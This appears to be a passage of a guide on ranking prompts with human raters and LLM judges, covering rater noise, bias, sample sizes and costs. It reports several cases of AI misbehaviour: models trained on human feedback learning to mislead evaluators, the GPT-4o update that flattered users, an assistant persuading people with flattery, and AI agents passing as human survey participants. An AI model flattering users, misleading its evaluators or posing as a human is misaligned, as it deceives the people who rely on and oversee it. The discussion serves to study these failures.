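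These scores work like strengths in the Bradley–Terry model, so the difference between two scores determines the chance that one prompt beats the other. Each time the user chooses, APOHF retrains the network so that past winners tend to score higher than the prompts they beat. Each choice therefore changes the predicted scores of similarly worded prompts, including those whose output the user has never seen.

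For the next comparison, APOHF takes the prompt with the highest predicted score. Its opponent is the prompt with the highest value of

h(x) + ν × uncertainty(x)

The uncertainty is large for a prompt that differs from the first one and from those in earlier comparisons, and ν sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. APOHF can therefore choose either a promising prompt or an unfamiliar one. At the end, it recommends the prompt with the highest predicted score among those it has tried.

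On 30 simple tasks, APOHF found better prompts on average than random search or a version of Double Thompson Sampling. On an antonym task, the first prompt was an instruction to put "un-" in front of each word, and scored 45%. After ten choices, APOHF had found an instruction to give the opposite of each word, which scored 70%. Some other tasks took 120 choices.

### Simulated users and real ones

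Lin and colleagues simulated all of those choices instead of asking people. They based the simulated user on each prompt's accuracy on 20 test questions, with the more accurate prompt more likely to win. If they had used accuracies between 0 and 1 directly as strengths in the Bradley–Terry formula, the user would have preferred a prompt with perfect accuracy to one with zero accuracy only 73% of the time. To reduce this noise, they rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a normal curve, the user would then pick the better of two random prompts about 96% of the time. The simulated user was also unbiased, so it did not favor long or polite answers.

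A real user would give much weaker signals than the simulated user. The two antonym prompts have accuracies of 70% and 45%, and the simulated user, which compares these averages, almost always picks the better prompt. A real user sees each prompt's answer to only one question, and often both answers are right or both are wrong. If the prompts' errors are independent and the user guesses when the answers are equally good, the better prompt wins only about 62% of the time. Lin and colleagues found that APOHF's advantage shrank as they made the choices noisier, and that all the methods did about equally well at the highest noise level.

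Their experiments with images and chatbot responses also used simulated users. The simulated user for images preferred whatever looked most like a chosen target picture, and the one for chatbot responses followed a model trained to predict human preferences. A simulation is more credible when someone has checked it against people's judgments. In *PanicToCalm*, GPT-4o simulated the preferences, and the majority of the three experts agreed with it on 88% of the 50 pairs.

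Later studies have used real people. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), 41 people used CUPID, a system that learns from their choices which language model suits them, and ten others tested a version for images. Participants wrote their own inputs. In each round, they saw two outputs from CUPID and two from a strong rival method, and picked the better output in each pair without knowing which pair came from which method. At the end, they rated the model each method had chosen for them. They were choosing a model rather than a prompt, but the same design would work for prompts. It also keeps the choices that guide the search separate from the final ratings of its result.

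*Promptimizer* (2025) comes closer to prompt ranking. Sixteen social media users wrote prompts to filter content for them, once with a tool that keeps the user in charge and once with an automatic optimiser. The study compared the tools on user preference and on how understandable and accurate the filters were. Most participants were graduate students, and sessions averaged 93 minutes, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to busier or less patient users.

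### What people notice

People who know the purpose of a task can apply criteria that nobody has written down. All the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study had a rule against hashtags in the output, but they interpreted it differently. One wanted the model to ignore #Nike, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character and suited only the second. The first participant had worked out the exact rule only after grading several outputs.

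Raters also find failures that the rubric leaves out. While grading, one participant discovered rules that were missing from the prompt. A member of the shop's staff might notice that a friendly, accurate reply asks the customer to post a broken mug back in an envelope. A current model would probably catch many such problems if the shop asked it to flag anything odd. But it can't take into account that the warehouse has stopped accepting returns this week unless somebody tells it.

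People are worse than software at some checks. Several of Shankar's participants didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as word count, so a program should check variant A's 80-word limit. Models can also help by suggesting criteria for the rubric. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions matched what they wanted, though they usually deleted some and added one or two of their own.

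A screen with only two buttons doesn't record most of what raters notice. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* let people add a comment in every round. The shop could ask raters for a one-line reason on every fifth pair, and whenever they find both replies unusable. It could then use those comments to decide what to fix in the winning prompt and to write criteria for an LLM judge.

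## How human rankings go wrong

Raters often disagree about the same outputs, and some of that disagreement is useful information. Mistakes that raters share are more dangerous, because their agreement makes the rankings look reliable.

### Careless errors and real differences

In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (Ge, Luo and colleagues, 2025), five experts ranked the pictures that eight models made for each of 200 prompts. Their agreement was 0.49 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). With five raters, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.36 between pairs of raters.

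Text is no easier to rate. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had members of their lab score work that other people had produced with a chatbot, with three raters for each task. The average correlation between two raters was 0.39 for pictures that had to match a target, 0.28 for job application messages and 0.23 for funny acronyms. The shop's emails are probably most like the job messages.

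If such disagreement is random error, averaging removes it fairly quickly. When r is the correlation between two single raters, the average of k raters correlates with the average of another k at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the job messages, this gives 0.54 with three raters and 0.80 with ten.

An average can be stable even when raters fall into two groups that want opposite things. Suppose ten raters split five to five between a warm reply and a short one. The shop can show them the same pair again a few days later, with the sides swapped. Raters who now pick the other reply were probably guessing or careless. If all ten pick the same reply as before, the shop has two kinds of customer, and adding raters will only measure the size of each group more precisely.

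Other signs of carelessness include implausibly fast answers, a long run of clicks on one side, and failed attention checks (questions with an obvious answer). In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) excluded 17 of 140 participants from their first experiment, 14 of them for failing such a check. The shop should set its rules for excluding raters before it sees any results, and it should never exclude people for disagreeing with the majority, because that would remove the customers whose needs differ.

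### Fatigue and drift

A tired rater may click at random. If the sides are shuffled, this pulls every win rate towards 50% without favouring any prompt. If prompt A would win 70% of its comparisons without random clicks, it wins 66% when a fifth of the clicks are random. But a tired rater may also pick whichever reply is quicker to read, and those errors all favour the 80-word prompt.

There is little direct evidence on how much raters' judgments change over a session. Morabito's participants did three tasks in a fixed order, and what they had been told about their chatbot affected them most on the last one. The effect may have grown over the session, or it may have been largest on the last task because that task was the most open-ended. Giving each rater the pairs in a different order makes it possible to separate the effect of position from differences between the pairs. The shop can then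 plot the time per pair, the tie rate and the win rate of the shorter reply against position in the session. If any of these changes sharply after the thirtieth pair, the sessions are too long.

### Small and unrepresentative pools

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 chatbots. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Because the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, chance should have affected all three averages about equally, so the larger effect of age is probably real. Prompts that run on one model differ less than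 chatbots do, so age may affect a prompt ranking less.

Collecting many judgements doesn't make up for having few raters. Suppose eight raters make 25 judgements each, and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 because they reflect the same taste. The 200 judgements are then equivalent to 200 / (1 + 24 × 0.1), or about 59 independent ones. If 40 raters make five judgements each, the 200 are equivalent to about 143. The tournament for the reading tutor relied on only eight judges, all from a single team.

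### When the majority's favourite fails a minority

Even a perfectly representative pool can pick a prompt that serves some users badly. Suppose a fifth of the shop's customers are still learning English, and the votes on prompts A (under 80 words) and B (polite reply) come out like this:

| Customers | Share of all customers | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read English easily | 80% | 35% | 65% |
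| Still learning English | 20% | 90% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 46% | 54% |

B wins overall, though nine in ten of the learners prefer A, perhaps because they can't follow B's longer sentences. A vote doesn't record how much the choice matters to the voter, so the majority's mild preference for warmth outweighs other customers' need to understand the reply.

One remedy is to compare the prompts by their win rate in the group where each does worst. That rate is 35% for A and 10% for B, so A ranks higher. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to mixtures of models, choosing each model's share so that the mixture does as well as possible in its worst group. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a method that used the pooled votes chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requiring good results for each language group spread the choice over four models.

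If the shop chose between A and B at random, many learners would still get the reply they can't follow. The shop would do better to let customers ask for a short version, or to use A whenever a customer's email suggests they need it.

Looking at groups separately takes more data. If 100 raters match the customer base, only 20 of them are learners, and a 10% result from 20 people has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 30%. The shop can recruit extra learners and reweight the overall result, as with rare types of email. It should also choose the groups in advance, because if it checks dozens of them, a few will show bad results by chance.

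### Confident and polished mistakes

Raters who can't check a reply's content have to judge it by visible features such as length, fluency and confidence. Petrova and colleagues cite research in which raters under-reported factual errors and favoured assertive answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback. After training, the evaluators' approval rose, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. In particular, they accepted more wrong answers as correct. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as hard for a non-expert to spot.

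Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust a persuasive source that keeps getting things wrong. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how much participants still trusted it.

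| Assistant's record | Persuaded people who had learned the right answers | Persuaded people who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, the assistant's bad record did not reduce its influence. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading them. However, the questions were deliberately confusing, and the assistant had instructions to persuade. A plain statement of the answer was much less persuasive than a conversation, so people who only read two emails may be harder to mislead. But raters who rank prompts seldom learn which replies were factually wrong, so they have little chance to notice that one prompt produces confident errors.

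Showing raters the model's reasoning may not help. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students who had passed a placement test judged whether answers to competition mathematics problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference is too small to show that explanations did harm, but nothing suggests that they helped. The form of an explanation may matter, since *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) found that AI advice improved people's judgement of claims in most presentation styles but not all.

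The shop can test how often its raters miss errors by taking some good replies, adding a promise of a refund that the customer isn't owed, and counting how often raters choose the altered version over the original. If customers choose both equally often, their votes can't show which prompt is more accurate, and staff have to judge accuracy instead. Showing raters the correct verdict on a few practice pairs may also help, given how much feedback helped Jones's participants.

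A similar check works for length. If B beats A overall but not on pairs where the replies are about equally long, B's advantage probably comes from length. Preferring a reply for its length isn't always an error, whether the judge is a human or an LLM.

### Ratings that follow expectations

Information about a system can also change how raters judge it. Morabito and colleagues assigned each of 162 paid participants one of six GPT or Claude models. Before starting, each participant saw a page describing their assigned model, a stronger one from the same family or a weaker one from the same family, with 54 people in each condition. They then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

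Before using the model, the people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. Their usefulness ratings were 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations. Three tasks with the model narrowed both gaps but didn't close them. The quality of the finished work rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the model's true capability, but the description of the model had no clear effect on it.

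Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. A coefficient of 1 would mean a perfect relationship.

| Possible predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence at the task | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The paper concludes that users rate "the pitch, not the product", but its evidence doesn't fully support this. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with the human raters' average. The human raters also agreed poorly with each other (0.298 on average). Scores this noisy would hide part of any real link between quality and users' ratings. Also, saying that a model exceeded expectations is already a favourable review, so it is unsurprising that the other ratings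 from users who said this rose too. The evidence that the description itself affects ratings is more convincing because it doesn't depend on GPT-5's scores.

In a prompt ranking, a remark such as "B is the new version" could have the same effect. Hiding the labels prevents this only if raters can't recognise a prompt from its replies. After the ranking, the shop can ask the raters which reply in each pair came from the new prompt. If they are right much more than half the time, the comparison was not fully blind.

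### When approval becomes the target

A team that keeps revising a prompt until people like it can end up exploiting its raters' weaknesses, just as an optimiser can exploit an LLM judge. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with a training update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Although OpenAI was training a model rather than ranking prompts, it relied on the same kind of evidence, which was whether users liked the answers.

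OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

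Standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update. Within days it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to limit the damage, and then restored the previous version. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

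In its account, OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. The A/B test's failure is clearer. A larger test would probably have shown the same approval with more confidence.

Experiments confirm that people rate agreeable answers higher, up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective assistant as less respectful than an ordinary or a flattering one. But *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once the flattery became obvious. Raters may therefore reject obvious flattery but still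 reward milder agreement that looks like good service.

For the shop, this might be a prompt that agrees with every complaint, including the mistaken ones. Customers may love the replies at first. To catch the problem, the shop needs to look at what happens later, such as whether customers have to write again or staff have to withdraw a promise. It can also test the prompt on emails from customers who are plainly wrong and have staff check whether the replies correct them. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns like those its expert testers raised, even when the A/B results look good.

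### When raters use a language model

The ranking becomes circular again if a paid rater pastes both replies into a chatbot and copies its answer. The team then has an LLM judge's ranking, with all its biases, labelled as human.

Researchers first measured crowd workers' use of language models on writing tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise a text. A follow-up on the research platform Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated around 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and showing the text as an image reduced use from 28% to 16%. The image would be a much weaker obstacle today, because chatbots can read screenshots.

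Later estimates vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one Prolific study behaved in ways that suggested they were using a language model. The best evidence on everyday use points to a much lower rate. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those cases. The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the study didn't cover.

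The problem extends to rankings, since about half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's own detector doesn't check. Workers were paid for 99.6% of the affected submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision had been made.

At a rate of 1%, the effect on most rankings would be negligible, but a small pool that happens to include a heavy user is at risk. Suppose an LLM judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, and the shop checks it against ten raters. If one rater gets every verdict from the model used as the judge, and those verdicts match the judge's 95% of the time, measured agreement rises to 72.5%. With four such raters it would be 80%, and the shop would trust the judge far too much.

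AI-generated answers are difficult to detect. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had noticed AI-generated ones. The most common clues were an AI-like style and implausibly fast work, neither of which is proof. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

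Fully automated participants are a growing risk because some now cost only electricity to run. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each. Two commercial agents failed an automated bot test every time, and a check for pasted text always caught two others. The three agents built entirely from open software usually passed both checks but always failed a third by following an instruction hidden in the page. No single check reliably caught all nine, though their written answers differed clearly from people's.

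The shop should therefore combine several checks. It can record when raters paste text and how long they spend on each pair, occasionally ask for a written reason, and limit how many judgements each person contributes. It can also compare each rater's verdicts with those of a few popular models and look more closely at anyone who agrees with one model far more than other raters do, though some people may just prefer the replies that the model picks. For a small ranking, the most reliable protection is to have people rate the replies in a supervised session.

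### Which failures more raters cure

Adding raters helps only when each one is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose every rater in the 2024 question-answering results had the average error rate on every question and erred independently. A majority of 25 raters would be right about 76% of the time before the model was trained on human feedback, but only about 19% of the time afterwards, compared with 41.5% for a single rater.

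The same distinction between noise and bias applies to the other failures:

| Failure | Do more raters cure it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Careless clicks | Yes, this is noise | Attention checks |
| Fatigue that causes random clicks | Yes, this is noise | Shorter sessions |
| Fatigue that favours short replies | No, this is bias | Shorter sessions |
| A few people's tastes dominate | Yes, if they are new people | Fewer judgements per person |
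| The pool differs from the users | No, this is bias | Different recruitment or weighting |
| The majority outvotes a minority | No, the average hides it | Separate results for each group |
| Polish or confidence hides errors | No, this is bias | Raters who know the facts |
| Raters expect one prompt to be better | No, this is bias | Hidden labels |
| Raters reward flattery | No, this is bias | Later outcomes and expert review |
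| Raters copy a language model | Only if few of them do | Written reasons or supervised sessions |

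## What each ranking costs in judgements, money and time

More judgements reduce the noise in a ranking, but each one takes time or money. How many a team needs depends mainly on how close the prompts are in quality.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose raters compare two prompts n times, and the better prompt has a true win rate of p. If the prompts were equally good, the observed win rate would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A test at the usual 5% level reports a difference when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. For the test to detect a real difference 80% of the time, p has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold:

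p − 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n = 1.4/√n

Solving for n gives

n = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 in this formula is 1.4 squared, and it matches the test's threshold only by coincidence.

A team that has to choose one of the two prompts may not need a significant result. If both cost the same to use, the better one only has to come out ahead. For that to happen 95% of the time, p has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 50%, and n falls to about 0.68 / (p − 0.5)².

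| True win rate | Comparisons to show a difference | Comparisons to pick the better prompt 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 17 |
| 65% | 87 | 30 |
| 60% | 196 | 68 |
| 55% | 784 | 271 |

Halving a win rate's distance from 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. A team that can't collect 784 comparisons won't reliably detect a 55% win rate, so it should choose between such close prompts on length or price.

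The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, that nobody declares a tie, and that the team tests only one pair. Real rankings usually break all three assumptions. If each rater makes five judgements, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the shop needs 274 judgements to learn as much as it would from 196 independent ones. If 40% of comparisons end in ties and the shop sets them aside, it needs 327 comparisons to get 196 clear choices. If the shop tests 15 pairs of equally good prompts, it has about a 54% chance of finding at least one false difference. A strict correction raises the number of judgements needed per pair from 196 to 357.

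### The bill for six prompts

Suppose the shop now has six prompt variants, which make 15 pairs, and wants to detect win rates of 60%. At 196 comparisons a pair, it needs 2,940 judgements. A rater who takes two minutes to read an email and two replies would need 98 hours. Using an LLM judge on each pair of replies in both orders would take 5,880 calls.

According to *What is your pricing?*, Prolific recommends paying raters at least $12 an hour and allows no less than $8. It adds a fee of 42.857% for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits. At $12 an hour, the raters receive $1,176 and Prolific $504, so the shop pays $1,680, or 57 cents per judgement. Underestimating the time doesn't save money for long, because Prolific checks the hourly rate against the median time raters take. If a judgement takes three minutes, the shop pays $2,520 at the same hourly rate.

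Expert raters cost more, but there is no standard price. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* advises higher pay for specialised skills but doesn't name a rate, and Prolific prices managed projects by quote. At a hypothetical $60 an hour, the 98 hours would cost the shop $8,400 with the fee. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses an illustrative price of $5 per human judgement, which would bring the bill to $14,700. If each judgement takes two minutes, that is $150 an hour, which is plausible for lawyers but too high for shoppers.

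Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose each call to the judge contains 1,000 tokens of instructions, email and replies, and the judge writes 200 tokens of explanation and verdict. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, an earlier Anthropic price list for Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's list from late September 2026, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

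| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of 5,880 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $118 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $47 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1 |

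All three companies charge half price for requests that can wait. Reasoning raises the cost, because providers bill it as output. If Gemini 4 Carbon wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, its bill would rise from $47 to $282, which is still only a sixth of what the raters cost.

### Set-up, waiting and repeats

The price per judgement leaves out the staff time that both methods need. For human ratings, staff have to write and pilot the instructions, build the rating page, recruit the raters and screen out careless answers. For an LLM judge, they have to write a rubric, test the judge for position bias, and check its judgements against human ones on the shop's own emails.

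The next table adds rough guesses for this work, with staff time at $50 an hour. Setup takes 20 hours for ranking with people, 12 for ranking with a judge, and 24 for a combination in which Opus 5.5 narrows the six prompts to two and people choose between them. Ranking with the judge alone also requires 200 human judgements, at 57 cents each, to validate the judge.

| | People only | Judge only | Judge narrows, people choose |
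|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $1,000 | $714 | $1,200 |
| Running the ranking | $1,680 | $47 | $159 |
| First ranking, total | $2,680 | $761 | $1,359 |
| Each repeat | $1,680 | $161 | $159 |
| First ranking and four repeats | $9,400 | $1,405 | $1,995 |

Set-up makes up most of the cost of a first ranking with a language-model judge, and more than a third of the cost with human raters, so a team that ranks prompts only once saves less by using a judge than it might expect from token prices. In this example it saves about $1,900, and one bad choice of prompt could easily cost that much.

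When the shop switches to a new target model, it has to generate new replies and judge them again, because its customers will no longer get the old replies and the new model may do best with a different prompt. It should also recheck the judge, because the new model's style may suit the judge better or worse. With this check included, repeating the judge's ranking costs about the same as having the judge pick two finalists and people choose between them.

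The shop doesn't always need to repeat the full ranking. Comparing only the current prompt with last time's runner-up takes 196 human comparisons and costs $112. But the shop could then miss a prompt that came fifth on the old model and works best on the new one.

Model prices also change between rankings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price a fifth lower than Fable 5.1's, while the price of Gemini 4 Carbon doubled on December 1, 2026, when a promotion ended. Each change amounts to about $24 for the shop's 5,880 calls, which matters much less than a change in the judge's verdicts after an upgrade.

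Waiting time can matter more than money. If a judge takes five seconds per call and the shop runs 20 calls at once, the 5,880 calls take about 25 minutes. Prolific has more than 200,000 active participants and says responses can start within hours. Forty raters would each need to work for about two and a half hours, so the shop could plausibly have its results in a day or two. Eight members of staff who each spend half an hour a day on the same judgements would need about five weeks. Experts are likely to be slower still, since they are harder to find and have other work. These waits are probably acceptable for a team choosing a prompt for the next six months, but they are too long for one that revises its prompt every day.

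### Getting the same answer from fewer judgements

The estimate of 98 hours is based on raters starting afresh for every pair. Much of their time goes into reading, so it helps to collect several judgements from each reading. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), participants rated how well ten types of advert would fit at each of 31 places in chatbot responses. They made 310 ratings in about 40 minutes, or one every eight seconds, for roughly $10.41. The shop could similarly ask raters to read one email with all six replies and put the replies in order, which settles all 15 pairs for that email. If each email takes six minutes, 196 emails take about 20 hours instead of 98. However, raters may take less care over the middle places than over a single pair.

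The Bradley–Terry model can also reduce the number of comparisons, because it uses results for A against C and C against B to help estimate A against B. When the prompts are close in strength, an indirect route carries half as much information as a direct comparison. With six prompts, every pair has four indirect routes, which triple the total information about that pair. About 65 comparisons per pair, or 980 in all, then give as much information as 2,940 would without the indirect routes, and the cost of the raters falls to $560.

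This saving depends on the prompts fitting a single scale of strength. In *UNICBE*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots and found 81 trios in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. There are hundreds of thousands of possible trios, and some of these cycles must be chance results among evenly matched chatbots, so a single scale seems a reasonable approximation. The shop can still compare its two leading prompts directly before it relies on the model's estimate.

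Another way to save judgements is to choose each comparison based on the results so far. UniCBE, a method by Yuan and colleagues, gives each possible comparison a weight that is the product of three numbers, then runs the comparison with the highest weight. The first number is higher for combinations of competitors and inputs that the judge has seldom seen, the second for pairs whose win rate is still uncertain, and the third for competitors with few comparisons.

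With GPT-4o as the judge, UniCBE needed over 17% fewer judgements than random selection to estimate the chatbots' scores equally well. For the shop, this would save about 17 of the 98 hours. When new chatbots were added over time, the saving was over 50%, because UniCBE concentrated the judgements on them. Prompt work is closer to this second case, since teams tend to add rewrites to a pool they have already ranked.

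UniCBE is designed to score every competitor accurately, but a team that only wants the winner can stop testing weak prompts early. The shop could start with 30 comparisons per pair, or 450 in total and 150 for each prompt. A prompt with a true win rate of 60% would then usually show a rate between 52% and 68%. The shop would drop the bottom three prompts and run 196 new comparisons on each of the three remaining pairs. The total would be 1,038 judgements, or about 35 hours. If the best prompt is only slightly better than the fourth best, an unlucky first round can eliminate it, but the shop would then lose little by using another.

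*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* proposes showing raters the inputs on which replies differ most. This cut ties by up to 54% among the top fifth of inputs. If 40% of comparisons would otherwise be ties, a 54% reduction would let the shop get 196 clear choices from 240 comparisons instead of 327. But it would have to generate replies to about 1,200 emails to find those 240, and the resulting win rate would be inflated.

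For an LLM judge that gives scores, the equivalent saving comes from repeating calls where its scores vary most. Saha and colleagues' method has the judge score every reply a few times to estimate the variation, then gives each further call to the reply whose average is least certain. Suppose the variance of the judge's scores is 1 for one reply and 9 for another. The method would divide 100 calls into about 10 and 90, which leaves both averages with a standard error of 0.32. An even split would need 180 calls to match that error for the second reply. In tests on a public set of rated chatbot responses, the method needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives, and its more precise averages also correlated better with human ratings. At current prices, though, halving the calls would save the shop less than the setup time would cost, unless it uses an expensive judge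 with long reasoning.

### Letting the judge narrow the field

The largest saving comes from giving the easy comparisons to a language-model judge. If Opus 5.5 narrows the six prompts to two, people need to make only 196 comparisons, which take about 6.5 hours and cost $112. The judge adds $47, for a total of $159, less than a tenth of the $1,680 it costs to rank all six with people.

The human raters can choose only from the prompts the judge keeps. Suppose customers like prompt A's short replies best, but the judge overrates long ones. The judge may rank A fourth, leaving customers to pick the better of two prompts that produce long-winded replies. The judge's bias has then ruled out the customers' favourite, even though people make the final choice. Adding raters to the final round would not reveal this, because none of them would see A's replies.

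Keeping three prompts instead of two lowers the risk and raises the human part to 588 comparisons, or $336. The shop could also check the judge's rejections by comparing each of the four dropped prompts with the judge's first choice 49 times, which adds 196 comparisons and $112. This has an 80% chance of detecting a given dropped prompt that people prefer to the judge's first choice 70% of the time, but only about a 30% chance if they prefer it 60% of the time. The final should include the prompt already in use, wherever the judge ranks it, because the shop needs to know whether a change is worthwhile.

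### What a judgement is worth

A judge's verdict may be more or less informative than a person's. Han and Kim compared the two on 23 pairs of chatbots for which the voters' win rate was at least ten percentage points from 50%. For each pair, they drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 or 100 votes and counted how often the sample had the same winner as the full set of votes. They did the same with each judge's verdicts. The table shows the smallest sample that matched the voters' winner at least 95% of the time.

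| Source | 25 enough | 50 needed | 100 needed | Never reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 pairs | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Han and Kim took the correct winner from the same votes they sampled, which favours the human votes, but Haiku and Flash-Lite still settled sooner. A likely reason is that every vote comes from a different person with different tastes, while a judge applies much the same taste each time. If people prefer A on 60% of inputs and a judge prefers it on 75%, the judge reaches the same conclusion sooner. Paid raters with clear instructions might be less noisy than Arena's voters.

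At the prices above, 25 Flash-Lite verdicts in both orders cost about 3 cents, while 50 human judgements cost about $29. But the other judges never reliably picked the voters' winner on 26% (Sonnet), 35% (Opus) or 70% (Luna) of the pairs, because their win rates were on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it. When a win rate is on the wrong side, the sample-size formula gives the number of verdicts needed to pick the wrong winner with confidence.

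A judge's price doesn't predict how well it will agree with people. Opus costs about 15 times as much as Flash-Lite but matched the voters less often, and Luna, the cheapest of the five, matched them least often. To find out which judge suits its emails, the shop has to pay for some human judgements.

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5 as a judge with individual human raters. They had 36 participants rate all 310 combinations of advert and position from 1 to 5, and compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. GPT-5's ratings correlated more strongly with the group average than those of 29 of the 36 people. Each person's ratings reflect personal tastes that the average smooths out, and GPT-5's may reflect fewer of them, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-5 understood adverts better than they did.

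They then calculated GPT-5's "rater equivalence", the number of people whose average rating would match the group as well as the judge did. They drew random committees of different sizes and measured how closely each committee's average followed the average of everyone outside it. GPT-5 did about as well as a committee of two. Larger committees did much better, but averaging several LLM judges brought only modest gains, possibly because the models are less independent than people are.

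The task was rating advert placement, not ranking prompts, and the participants were highly educated people in China reading English text. GPT-5 is also an old model now. Newer judges may be equivalent to more than two raters, although the strongest models in the study levelled off at a correlation of about 0.66 with the human average.

A language-model judge this good is a bargain for a team that would otherwise ask one or two people about each output. Two of Xu's participants cost about $21 for all 310 ratings, and ten cost about $104. A team that wants the accuracy of ten participants can't get it by spending the same money on more language-model judges.

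## Using a small human sample to check and correct the judge

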